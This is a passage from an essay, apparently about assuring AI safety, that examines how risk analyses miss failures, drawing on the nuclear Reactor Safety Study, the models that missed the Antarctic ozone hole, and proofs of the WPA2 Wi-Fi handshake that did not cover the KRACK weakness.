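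The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. They tried to list every important way a reactor could melt, but later accidents showed that their list was incomplete.

### From a leaking pipe to a frequency

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. Rasmussen's team looked at two ways a reactor can lose cooling. A pipe can break and let the cooling water escape, or the systems that remove the remaining heat can fail after a disturbance, such as a power cut, forces the reactor to shut down. Engineers call such a disturbance a transient.

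An event tree starts with one such event and branches forward at each safety system, which either works or fails. Fault trees, like the one for the car that won't start, give the probability that each system fails.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through one valve. Each pump fails one time in 20, so if they fail independently, both fail with probability 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.0025. There is also a 0.0075 chance that a maintenance crew has left the valve shut. Either problem disables the system, so the fault tree adds the two figures to get about 0.01. The event tree then multiplies:

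0.001 breaks per year × 0.01 = 0.00001 melts per year

This route therefore melts a reactor once in 100,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of routes and added up the ones that mattered, getting a total of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 in 100,000, with an error factor of 5 in either direction. With 100 reactors running, the country could expect a melt about once in 200 years. Few melts would kill many people. The summary put the yearly chance of an accident at any of the 100 plants killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million, the same as for a meteor striking a populated area.

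The summary also conceded that there was "no way of proving" that the team had considered every accident, but argued that its systematic approach made it unlikely to have overlooked one that would significantly change the risk. Like the third condition in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, this made the assumption of completeness explicit but gave a sceptic no guidance on where to look for omissions.

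### What the Lewis committee concluded

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the commission appointed seven outsiders, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review them. The group included past critics and past defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that the error band was too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

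They wrote that nobody can construct a mathematically complete set of trees, and that an analyst can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that the missing contributions are small. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, and knew of none found since 1975. Some of them thought that unidentified accidents might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

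One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show that the combined risk of the many known and unknown accidents was well below the limit set by experience. Arithmetic supports his doubt, since a thousand missing routes, each with a frequency of one in 20 million, would double the study's total, even though an analyst could reasonably dismiss any one of them.

The committee was harshest about the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts that the analysis treats as independent. One example was the failure of three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred affects all three, they all fail one time in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean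 of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The team knew that an interaction was missing, but the number it used to account for it depended mostly on the choice of average.

The study was also hard to read. It was nearly a foot thick, and the committee called it inscrutable because readers could rarely follow a calculation from start to finish. About 90 organisations and individuals had sent some 1,800 pages of comments on the 1974 draft. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the committee's findings, Rasmussen's staff had failed to acknowledge some cogent criticisms and evaded others. The episode is therefore a poor test of what a model audit can achieve, since the auditors struggled to follow even what the study did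 include.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and the final report, workers accidentally started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned cables belonging to safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The builders had broken rules about keeping such cables apart. After five and a half hours, the staff had lost control of all eleven valves that relieve the reactor's pressure. The only pump still adding water was meant for another purpose and was too small to suffice for long. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

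The team had considered large cable fires, but the draft did not estimate how often they would melt a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final version, put the frequency at about one in 100,000 reactor-years, based on Browns Ferry alone. This was equal to a fifth of the team's total meltdown frequency, and the team did not consider it a major contribution. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced that fires mattered so little. More generally, the draft had underrated the chance that one cause would defeat several safety systems. But the team had correctly identified the danger that the Browns Ferry staff faced that night, which was that the reactor's heat would boil away its water even after shutdown.

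The staff's improvisation points to an omission that made the study too pessimistic. Its trees made little allowance for people finding ways to cope during an accident, which Lewis and colleagues considered a major source of excessive caution.

The fire also shows how hard it is to interpret a near miss. Rasmussen's team calculated that such a fire would lead to a melt about one time in 300. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because frequent use had emptied their shared supply of compressed air. The team's calculation treated the time of failure as random, which implied a 63 per cent chance that the valves would fail sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank about a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next. The fire had exposed one omission, and the team analysed it with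 a model that left out why the valves failed.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, which had been working, and about half the core melted.

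Rasmussen's team deserves credit for identifying roughly the right problems to look for. They had concluded that small leaks, transients and human error contributed substantially to the risk, and all three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators had not changed their research and inspection priorities to match these findings. The study's fault trees also allowed for maintenance errors, and at Three Mile Island someone had left valves shut in the backup water supply to the steam generators.

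The missing pathway was misdiagnosis of the reactor's state, which led the operators to deliberately turn down a working safety system. If the committee's suspicions were right, the study had also underrated how much operators could worsen an accident. Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators might do so "in ways that are intrinsically hard to analyze". The team had also studied only two reactors in detail before extending the results to about a hundred, and the reactor at Three Mile Island came from a different manufacturer than either.

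In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and was not damaged. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, under John Kemeny, found that an engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators might repeat the mistake. The review of a real event had thus identified the missing pathway before the accident, but nobody with the power to act on the warning did so, and it never reached the plants.

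### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators and electrical equipment, and the cores of three reactors melted. Rasmussen's team had estimated risks only for American plants, so the accident is weak evidence about the accuracy of their total. It is still a fair test of their list, because the Japanese reactors were similar to the boiling-water reactor they had studied.

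The Reactor Safety Study included the final steps of the Fukushima accident, in which a reactor loses outside power, then every cooling system, and melts. It also listed tidal waves among the external forces that might cause an accident, but concluded that external events as a whole would not have a major effect on the risk. It calculated the risk for each reactor separately and left out disasters that strike several reactors on one site. At Fukushima, explosions at one reactor hampered work at its neighbours.

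The tsunami itself was a recognised hazard by then. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the common causes that plants should guard against, and the Japanese plant was designed for a tsunami of about six metres. In 2008 staff at its owner, TEPCO, calculated that a wave could reach more than 15 metres. The false assumption about height had been written down and then disputed, as should happen in a model audit, but the company asked for further study and did not build higher defences.

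### Predicted and observed melts

American commercial reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one melt, at Three Mile Island. That rate is four times the study's estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years and just inside its error band. If the estimate were exactly right, there would still have been a 22 per cent chance of at least one melt in that time, so the record does not refute it. The timing fits the estimate less well, because the melt came after the industry had run for only about 500 reactor-years, and the estimate implies only a 2.5 per cent chance of a melt by then. Plants also changed a great deal after the accident, so the later, safer years partly reflect repairs to the faults it exposed.

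*How Safe Is Nuclear Power?*, a 2016 article by Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimated the worldwide rate at one melt in 3,704 reactor-years, more than five times Rasmussen's figure. Analysts disagree about whether such counts should include partial melts and early reactors, whether Fukushima was one event or three, and whether Chernobyl, a very different Soviet design, is relevant to other reactors. Rose and Sweeting's rate is based on four accidents, so adding or removing one changes it by a quarter.

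Some in the industry believed the study had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the mean was most likely 12 times too high. If the true rate had been one in 240,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt within 500 reactor-years would have been about 0.2 per cent. But it agrees with the study's critics that the error bars were too narrow, and puts the factor at 13.

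### Why a missing failure lowers the total

In the hospital regressions, an omitted variable could push an estimate up or down, but leaving a failure off a list can only make the total too low, because every entry adds to it. In the example with two pumps and a valve, an analyst who forgot the valve would put the chance of losing the cooling system at 0.0025 instead of 0.01, and the frequency of melts at one in 400,000 instead of one in 100,000. People who saw a pruned fault tree for the car made the same kind of mistake.

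The final figure can still be too high if other entries are pessimistic enough, or if the analyst has also left out ways of recovering. Lewis and colleagues found some errors that raised the figure and others that lowered it, and saw no way to balance them, so they would not say whether the total was high or low. In NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported new failures, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps and unexpected dependencies between systems, but also new ways to recover during an accident.

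Giving a failure a probability of zero has the same effect as leaving it out of the assessment. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objects that plant risk assessments assume that ageing does no damage, although ageing materials have killed four workers. The assessments also treat reactor pressure vessels as unable to fail, although one plant, Yankee Rowe, had to close because its vessel had become brittle.

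### Allowing for an unsound analysis

If omissions tend to make the total too low, an analyst might try to correct for them. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way of doing so in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the accident and let A mean that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the published estimate, weighted by the chance that the analysis is sound. The second covers the case in which it isn't. Suppose that the study's figure of 5 in 100,000 is right if the analysis is sound, that there is a 1 per cent chance that it is unsound, and that in that case a reactor has a 1 per cent chance of melting each year. Then

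P(X) = 0.00005 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000495 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.00015

The estimate triples to about 15 in 100,000, and two-thirds of the new figure comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result. The same would be true of any analysis that puts the chance of an accident far below the chance that the analysis itself contains a serious mistake.

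The two 1 per cent figures are arbitrary, however, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Chance that the analysis is unsound | Yearly chance of a melt if it is | Combined estimate, per 100,000 reactor-years | Compared with the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 6 | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 1% | 15 | 3 times |
| 10% | 0.1% | 14.5 | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 1% | 104.5 | 21 times |

The operating record can rule out some of these inputs. If reactors melted at a rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of no melt in the 200 reactor-years before the study would have been only 13 per cent, and the United States would have had about 50 melts by now. A rate of 0.1 per cent fits the record better, and with a 1 per cent chance of an unsound analysis it raises the estimate by only a fifth. A new technology has no operating record that could limit the second term in this way. The formula also treats an analysis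 as either sound or unsound, whereas Rasmussen's was right about small leaks and wrong about fires.

### What regulators do about it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines such calculations with engineering judgement when it regulates plants. It published guidance on their uncertainties, NUREG-1855, in 2009 and revised it in 2017. NUREG-1855 treats completeness uncertainty as a separate category and divides it into gaps analysts know about and gaps they don't.

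For a known gap, an analyst can first try to screen the hazard out by showing that it is too rare or too weak to matter, as with a tsunami at a plant far from the sea. The analyst can also bound the risk by replacing a detailed model with a deliberately pessimistic one. For example, the Reactor Safety Study estimated that fragments of a broken turbine would pierce the containment building at most 1.2 times in 100,000 reactor-years. Even if every such fragment caused a meltdown, the total meltdown frequency would rise by less than a quarter. If the bound is too high to ignore, the analyst has to model the hazard in detail.

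Neither technique works on gaps that nobody has noticed, so for those the guidance relies on the plant's design and operation. Safety margins make equipment stronger than the calculations require. Defence in depth provides several different barriers, so a mistake about one need not be disastrous. After Fukushima the commission ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators, which staff can connect if the permanent ones fail. Plants don't have to predict which disaster will disable the permanent equipment, though they still have to store the portable equipment where the same disaster won't destroy it. The commission's earlier report NUREG-1150 also advises caution about any core-damage frequency below one per 100,000 reactor-years, because of remaining uncertainties such as events that the analysis left out.

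Regulators also study near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 report for the commission that screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. Its analysts examined 529 in detail and identified 169 as possible first steps towards a serious accident, 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second. For each event, the analysts took the failures that had happened as given and estimated the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. This method includes failures that no one had listed in advance, but the estimate still relies on a model and can contain the same mistake about the relief valves.

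Near misses are most informative when an accident needs several independent failures. Lewis and colleagues imagined an accident that requires three, each with a chance of one in 100. Over 10,000 occasions, each failure would occur about 100 times, giving engineers plenty of opportunities to learn, while the accident itself would have only a 1 per cent chance of happening even once. A common cause may give far fewer warnings, because a single flood can disable everything at once. One such warning came in December 1999, when a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment, more than 11 years before the tsunami reached Fukushima.

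## The Antarctic ozone hole and a reaction missing from the models

Models of the ozone layer were far easier to inspect than the Reactor Safety Study. Scientists published them in journals, compared them with one another and reviewed them every few years. Yet for more than a decade the standard models left out the chemistry that by the early 1980s was destroying much of the ozone over Antarctica every spring.

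Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Scientists measure the total amount above a place in Dobson units (DU). A typical amount is 300 DU, which would form a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick if brought down to ground level.

### The chemistry in the models

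In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. But the second step needs single oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the stratosphere. The models therefore predicted the worst damage about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone to lose. Lower down, they had most of the chlorine in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which don't attack ozone. In a review, the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon (1999) stresses that the harm depends on how chlorine divides between these inert forms and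 the destructive ones, Cl and ClO. In the models, only reactions between gases controlled this division.

The predictions changed a great deal. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of a 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues give a series of one Californian laboratory's predictions of the eventual change in total ozone if CFC emissions continued at their 1974 rate.

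| Year of calculation | 1975 | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual change in ozone | −14% | −7% | −19% | −5% | −4% | −7% |

Official estimates of the eventual loss also rose, from 7.5 per cent by a US National Academy of Sciences panel in 1976 to 16.5 per cent by its successor, according to Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*. Most of the changes in the estimates came from new laboratory measurements of reaction rates, but some came from adding reactions that modellers had overlooked. Ordinary scientific work had already found several omissions, and Johnston and colleagues thought it reasonable to hope that "omission of critical steps is now less likely".

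*Introduction and Science Summary*, the opening chapter of the same assessment, by Cox, Wofsy and colleagues, summarizes what models predicted as of 1985. Models that treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 8 per cent at 1980 emission rates. Models that added latitude predicted a loss of about 9 per cent on average and 14 per cent near the poles. The loss would stay below 3 per cent for the next 70 years if emissions grew by no more than 1.5 per cent a year while other gases also increased.

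To estimate uncertainty, modellers ran their models hundreds of times, varying the reaction rates at random within the laboratory errors. One such study gave an ozone loss of 5.7 per cent, plus or minus 5.4. But every run used the same list of reactions, so the range left out completeness uncertainty, the possibility that the list was missing a reaction. In another study, the analysts dropped two of 100 pairs of runs because the predicted ozone changes were extreme. Those runs also had much less reactive nitrogen than anyone had measured, which was a fair reason to doubt that they represented typical conditions. But the air over Antarctica in spring turned out to be low in reactive nitrogen too.

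### The measurements at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since 1957. The October average was around 300 Dobson units in the early years and fell below 200 in 1983. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the record in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. Ozone in 1980–84 was between 5 and 30 per cent lower than in 1957–73, depending on the season, with the largest losses in spring. Johnston and colleagues compared these losses with a model that gave a loss of 2 to 3 per cent over the poles. They had time only to recommend the finding for close attention.

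Farman and colleagues also objected that people "often accepted by default" the results of single-column models as global, although the models described the air at 30° north. A careful reader could have made this criticism years earlier, without any measurements.

The winds in the lower stratosphere seemed not to have changed, so Farman and colleagues suspected a chemical cause and blamed chlorine. They were right about chlorine but wrong about how it destroyed ozone. Their explanation still relied on reactions between gases, and they proposed that very low temperatures and rising chlorine levels had shifted the balance of those reactions toward ozone loss.

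### How clouds release chlorine

Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed the missing step in 1986. During the polar night, strong winds circle Antarctica and cut off the air inside, which cools to below about −78 °C. Thin clouds of ice and nitric acid then form in a stratosphere that is normally too dry for clouds. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which barely react as gases, react quickly on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

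HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The reaction converts two inert chlorine compounds into chlorine gas (Cl₂). The nitric acid (HNO₃) it also produces stays in the particles, which increases ozone loss because the nitrogen in the acid would otherwise help turn ClO back into harmless chlorine nitrate. Little ozone is destroyed while it is dark. When the sun returns at the end of winter, its light splits each Cl₂ molecule into two chlorine atoms, which attack ozone.

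The clouds form between about 10 and 25 kilometres up, where ozone is most plentiful but single oxygen atoms are scarce. The original cycle needs those atoms for its second step, so it would soon stall. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina worked out a different cycle that doesn't need them. Two ClO molecules join, sunlight breaks up the pair, and both chlorine atoms are free again. The ozone destruction stops later in spring, when the air warms, the clouds evaporate and the ring of winds breaks up.

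The models already contained hydrogen chloride, chlorine nitrate and nitric acid, but they lacked the cloud surface and the reaction that occurs on it. An auditor could therefore have checked every compound and every listed reaction rate and found no errors.

### Chlorine, wind or the sun

Other explanations were still credible in 1986. One theory was that air with little ozone was welling up from below. Another was that a very active sun around 1980 had produced nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which later sank and destroyed ozone. Bowman (1986) found signs in satellite data that changes in circulation had contributed. *Antarctic ozone decline* describes a special journal issue that November with more than 40 papers on the subject, including an overview that still found no clear link to pollution. It also notes that ozone at several stations was 15 to 30 per cent higher in October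 1986 than in October 1985, and that the ring of winds had lasted two weeks longer in 1985.

Measurements could distinguish the theories because each implied a different mixture of gases. Solar activity should have left plenty of nitrogen oxides. Rising air should have carried up nitrous oxide, which comes from the ground. Reactions on clouds should have left a lot of ClO and very little nitrogen dioxide.

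In 1986 Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo station that found high levels of reactive chlorine and little nitrogen dioxide, which was strong evidence against the solar theory. In 1987 NASA flew a research aircraft from Chile into the cold air at about 18 kilometres. It measured ClO at a hundred or more times the normal level, and by mid-September ozone fell sharply just where ClO rose. Nitrous oxide was low, so the air had been sinking. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, calls this evidence definitive. Circulation still matters because it determines how cold the air gets and how long it stays cold, which helps explain why ozone loss is milder in some years.

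### Had anyone proposed it?

The missing reaction had been described in print before anyone explained the hole. *Stratospheric Chemistry*, another chapter of the 1985 assessment, notes that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on surfaces to make chlorine gas and nitric acid. It cites a 1975 discussion of reactions on airborne particles and mentions high polar clouds as a place where such reactions might occur, but concludes that the effects of particles on ozone chemistry "are minor and are unlikely to change our overall picture". Johnston and colleagues, however, found it "quite conceivable" that such reactions were significant, but left them out of the predictions because nobody had measured how fast they would go in the stratosphere. Chemists knew the reaction mainly as a nuisance that took place on the walls of their apparatus and spoiled measurements of gases.

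Regulators of nuclear plants would call this a known gap, since the chemists knew about the reaction and had tried to justify leaving it out. They calculated how fast it would have to be to matter. If a molecule hits a particle about once in 10,000 seconds, the reaction matters once one collision in 2,000 succeeds, which gives the molecule a lifetime of about eight months. *Heterogeneous Processes*, a chapter of a later assessment, reports that the reaction is "very efficient" on surfaces that imitate polar clouds. If one collision in ten succeeds, a cautious figure for such surfaces, the molecule lasts little more than a day. A laboratory experiment with a cold enough surface could have shown this without measurements from Antarctica.

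So reviewers who went beyond the models to the chemical literature did find the omission, but they misjudged its importance. Their mistake looks worse in hindsight than it was. Johnston and colleagues also singled out another omission, the chemistry of sodium from burnt-up meteors, which had nothing to do with the ozone hole. A reader in 1985 had no good way to tell which omission was serious. Even the first theories of the hole did not work out the rates of the cloud reactions, and *Heterogeneous physicochemistry of the winter polar stratosphere* calls them all incomplete for that reason.

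About 150 scientists contributed to the assessment, and they held more than 30 working meetings before the peer review, so the problem wasn't a lack of reviewers either. In their summary, Cox and colleagues recommend continuing to look for "possible missing chemistry". As with the AI judges that checked clinical notes, a general instruction to look for gaps did little to show which gap mattered. The record from Halley Bay showed where and in which season to look, and about a year later Solomon and colleagues published the cloud reaction as an explanation.

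### What happened to the satellite readings

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1978. In the popular story, NASA's computers threw out the low values as errors, and NASA found the hole only when it rechecked its data after the British announcement. NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* gives a milder version, in which software set the odd values aside and people "simply overlooked" them. The atmospheric chemists at the NASA branch that did the work disagree, answering "No, not exactly" to the question of whether computers had rejected the data.

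Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the data, explained what happened in a letter to a statistician who had tried to trace the story. His account appears in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). According to McPeters, the software flagged any value below 180 DU as possibly wrong, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before, but it never deleted readings. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team reached the October 1983 data in mid-1984 and noticed a sudden jump in the number of flags.

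The team suspected that the instrument was failing, since the satellite had long outlived its one-year design life. They compared its readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which showed a normal 300 DU. The station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) recounts that the station's readings for October 1984 finally agreed with the satellite's. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman and colleagues published between the submission and the conference.

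In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, a member of the British team, had already written to a NASA centre at Wallops Island, reporting ozone values of about 200 DU and asking whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops didn't manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there passed the question to the centre that did.

Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, but the conference summary supports their dates. Farman was more critical. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, he says that NASA was flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and "no-one was looking at it", but also that NASA knew by about January 1985, before his paper came out. McPeters traces the myth to a colleague who had not worked on the processing and gave a wrong answer on television.

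### Monitors that share the model's assumptions

The flags had some use, but the episode shows a weakness in the run-time monitors proposed for AI systems, because the observations they rely on often depend on a model too. The satellite measured scattered sunlight, and software converted the measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. The ozone totals in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 DU, so the software could not reliably process a value far below 200. The profiles came from past measurements, not from the models of chlorine chemistry, but the profiles and the models both assumed an atmosphere much like the one people already knew.

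Suppose the water heater's monitor discards any temperature above 95 °C as a sensor fault, because the heat equation rules it out. If a forgotten solar coil then boils the tank, the monitor discards the readings that should trigger the fallback. NASA's team avoided this problem by keeping and counting the flagged values, and a jump in the count alerted them. The delay came from the independent check, which was wrong when they needed it.

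A fixed limit also misses a slow decline. October ozone could fall from 300 to 181 DU without being flagged. Shanklin's value of 200 DU would not have surprised the satellite team by itself, because satellites had measured values that low over Antarctica since 1970. The surprise was the long downward trend, which decades of comparable readings at Halley Bay revealed.

Flags had clustered over Antarctica in earlier data. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting where the software had failed on data from 1970–71. One kind of failure, triggered by ozone values below a limit of about 200 DU, occurred mostly over the Antarctic. He showed the plots to senior scientists in 1978, and they discussed them for most of an hour without resolving the matter. He regards the pattern as an early sign of ozone loss, but he was recalling it decades later, and Bhartia and McPeters say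 it was unclear at the time whether such values were real or errors.

The chlorine models more directly influenced where people looked. They implied that the damage would appear first near 40 kilometres and that total ozone would fall by only about 1 per cent a decade. Cox and colleagues report that measurements from the worldwide network of ground stations showed no significant trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1983. This seemed to support the models, although a global average can obscure a large loss in one region and one season.

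### What the incomplete models got right

Despite what they left out, the models were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, and governments acted on them before anyone knew of the hole. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans in 1978, as Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) recounts. In March 1985, two months before Farman and colleagues published, 21 nations adopted the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer. Its successor, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, set limits on CFCs while the NASA aircraft was still flying over Antarctica. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), scientific assessments provided the basis for negotiating both agreements. Bhartia and McPeters think the hole may not have directly influenced the signing of the protocol, although it greatly helped the public and politicians accept the cuts that followed.

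The omission may still have delayed controls. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and in some models rising carbon dioxide and methane could cancel it out. Anyone who wanted to postpone controls could cite those figures, while ozone over Halley Bay had already fallen by almost a third.

Scientists also needed the models to interpret the measurements. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low ozone over the Syowa station in 1984, but he offered no explanation and few people noticed. Farman and colleagues plotted their falling ozone against rising CFCs, a comparison that made sense only because chemists had spent a decade modelling what chlorine does to ozone. They also published in *Nature*, which has many more readers than conference proceedings.

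## Software and protocols proved correct, with faults outside the proof

Programmers decide what their programs do, whereas chemists had to discover which reactions take place in the stratosphere. Some programmers also prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. These proofs have a good record, but people have still found serious faults in software and protocols that had been proved correct. Most of the faults were in something the proof didn't cover.

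### What a machine-checked proof covers

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. The programmer states a theorem about the program and proves it in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, which may be an AI.

Lean is a popular language for writing both programs and proofs. Its designer wants the kernel, the core of the proof checker, to be a few thousand lines of code that people can audit completely (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*). Several people have written their own kernels for Lean, and disagreements between them can expose bugs that no single kernel would catch (Lean, 2026).

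Everything else the theorem depends on belongs to the trusted base. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides this base into the specification, the verification tools (such as the checker and the compiler) and whatever the program runs on, including libraries, the operating system and the hardware. A mistake in any of them can make a correct proof useless. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that theorem, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

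Until recently, proofs were rare because they took so much work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. It also describes language models proving difficult properties of a decompression program in about 20 minutes.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

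WPA2 is a security protocol that came into use in the mid-2000s and still protects many Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a new secret key for encrypting their traffic.

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, published a security proof covering the handshake, showing that it produces a secret key and lets each side confirm the other's identity. They used a logic designed for protocols, without machine checking, and Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, call the results "proof sketches". But the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017) that the reasoning seems to be correct.

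In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven in Belgium, showed that someone within radio range could still read traffic from almost any device that used WPA2. The weakness lay in the connection between the handshake and the encryption. Each time a device encrypts a message, it combines the key with a counter, which then goes up by one. If the device reuses a key with the same counter value, an eavesdropper can compare the two encrypted messages and may work out what they contain.

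A device sets the counter to zero when it installs a key. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the router resends the third handshake message if it receives no confirmation. A device that had already received that message would install the same key again and reset the counter to zero. This can happen by accident when noise blocks the confirmation, or an attacker can cause it.

The theorems of 2005 remained true. The key stayed secret, and an attacker still couldn't forge handshake messages or impersonate either side. However, the proof didn't represent the installation of a key as an event that could happen twice, or the counter that it resets. Cremers and colleagues list three simplifications in the model, each of which would have been enough to hide the weakness:

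- It left out the properties of the encryption that uses the key.
- It left out every counter except the one for the group key, which protects broadcasts to all the devices on a network.
- It treated each protocol as a straight line of messages, without the loops that let a device return to an earlier step.

The model also included the stated assumption that the group-key counter only ever increases, which is false for devices that follow the Wi-Fi standard. A reader could have disputed this, yet the weakness remained unknown for 12 years. Anyone who wondered about lost messages might have been reassured by the abstract's claim that the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". That claim is true as far as the secrecy of the key is concerned.

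The literature on encryption contained a better clue. As Green explains, other researchers had proved that WPA2's main encryption method was secure, provided that the counter never repeated for the same key. An auditor who looked for the part of the handshake that guaranteed this condition would not have found one. People had studied the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently not how they fitted together. Green blames the difficulty of the work, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of parts. He also blames the standard's publisher, which gave researchers free access only after six months, about as long as manufacturers needed to build the standard into their hardware.

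Vanhoef found the weakness by reading a program rather than the proof. While finishing another paper, he was rechecking code in the operating system OpenBSD that he had already read about a hundred times. He noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. He hadn't asked that in his earlier readings, perhaps because each line looks fine when it runs once.

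### Adding the missing behaviour

The protocol was hard to repair without a fuller model. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested changes and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different fix. In 2018 they found ways around both their own changes and the adopted fix. Some of the new attacks used sleep mode, which lets a phone save power by ignoring certain traffic and seems unrelated to security.

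Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included repeated messages, key installation, counters and sleep mode. It consists of seven interacting state machines, each describing the stages a device can be in and what moves it from one to another. The attacker in the model controls the whole network. They also overapproximated the attacker's power by assuming that if a device ever reuses a counter value with a key, the attacker immediately learns the key. In reality the attacker would learn less.

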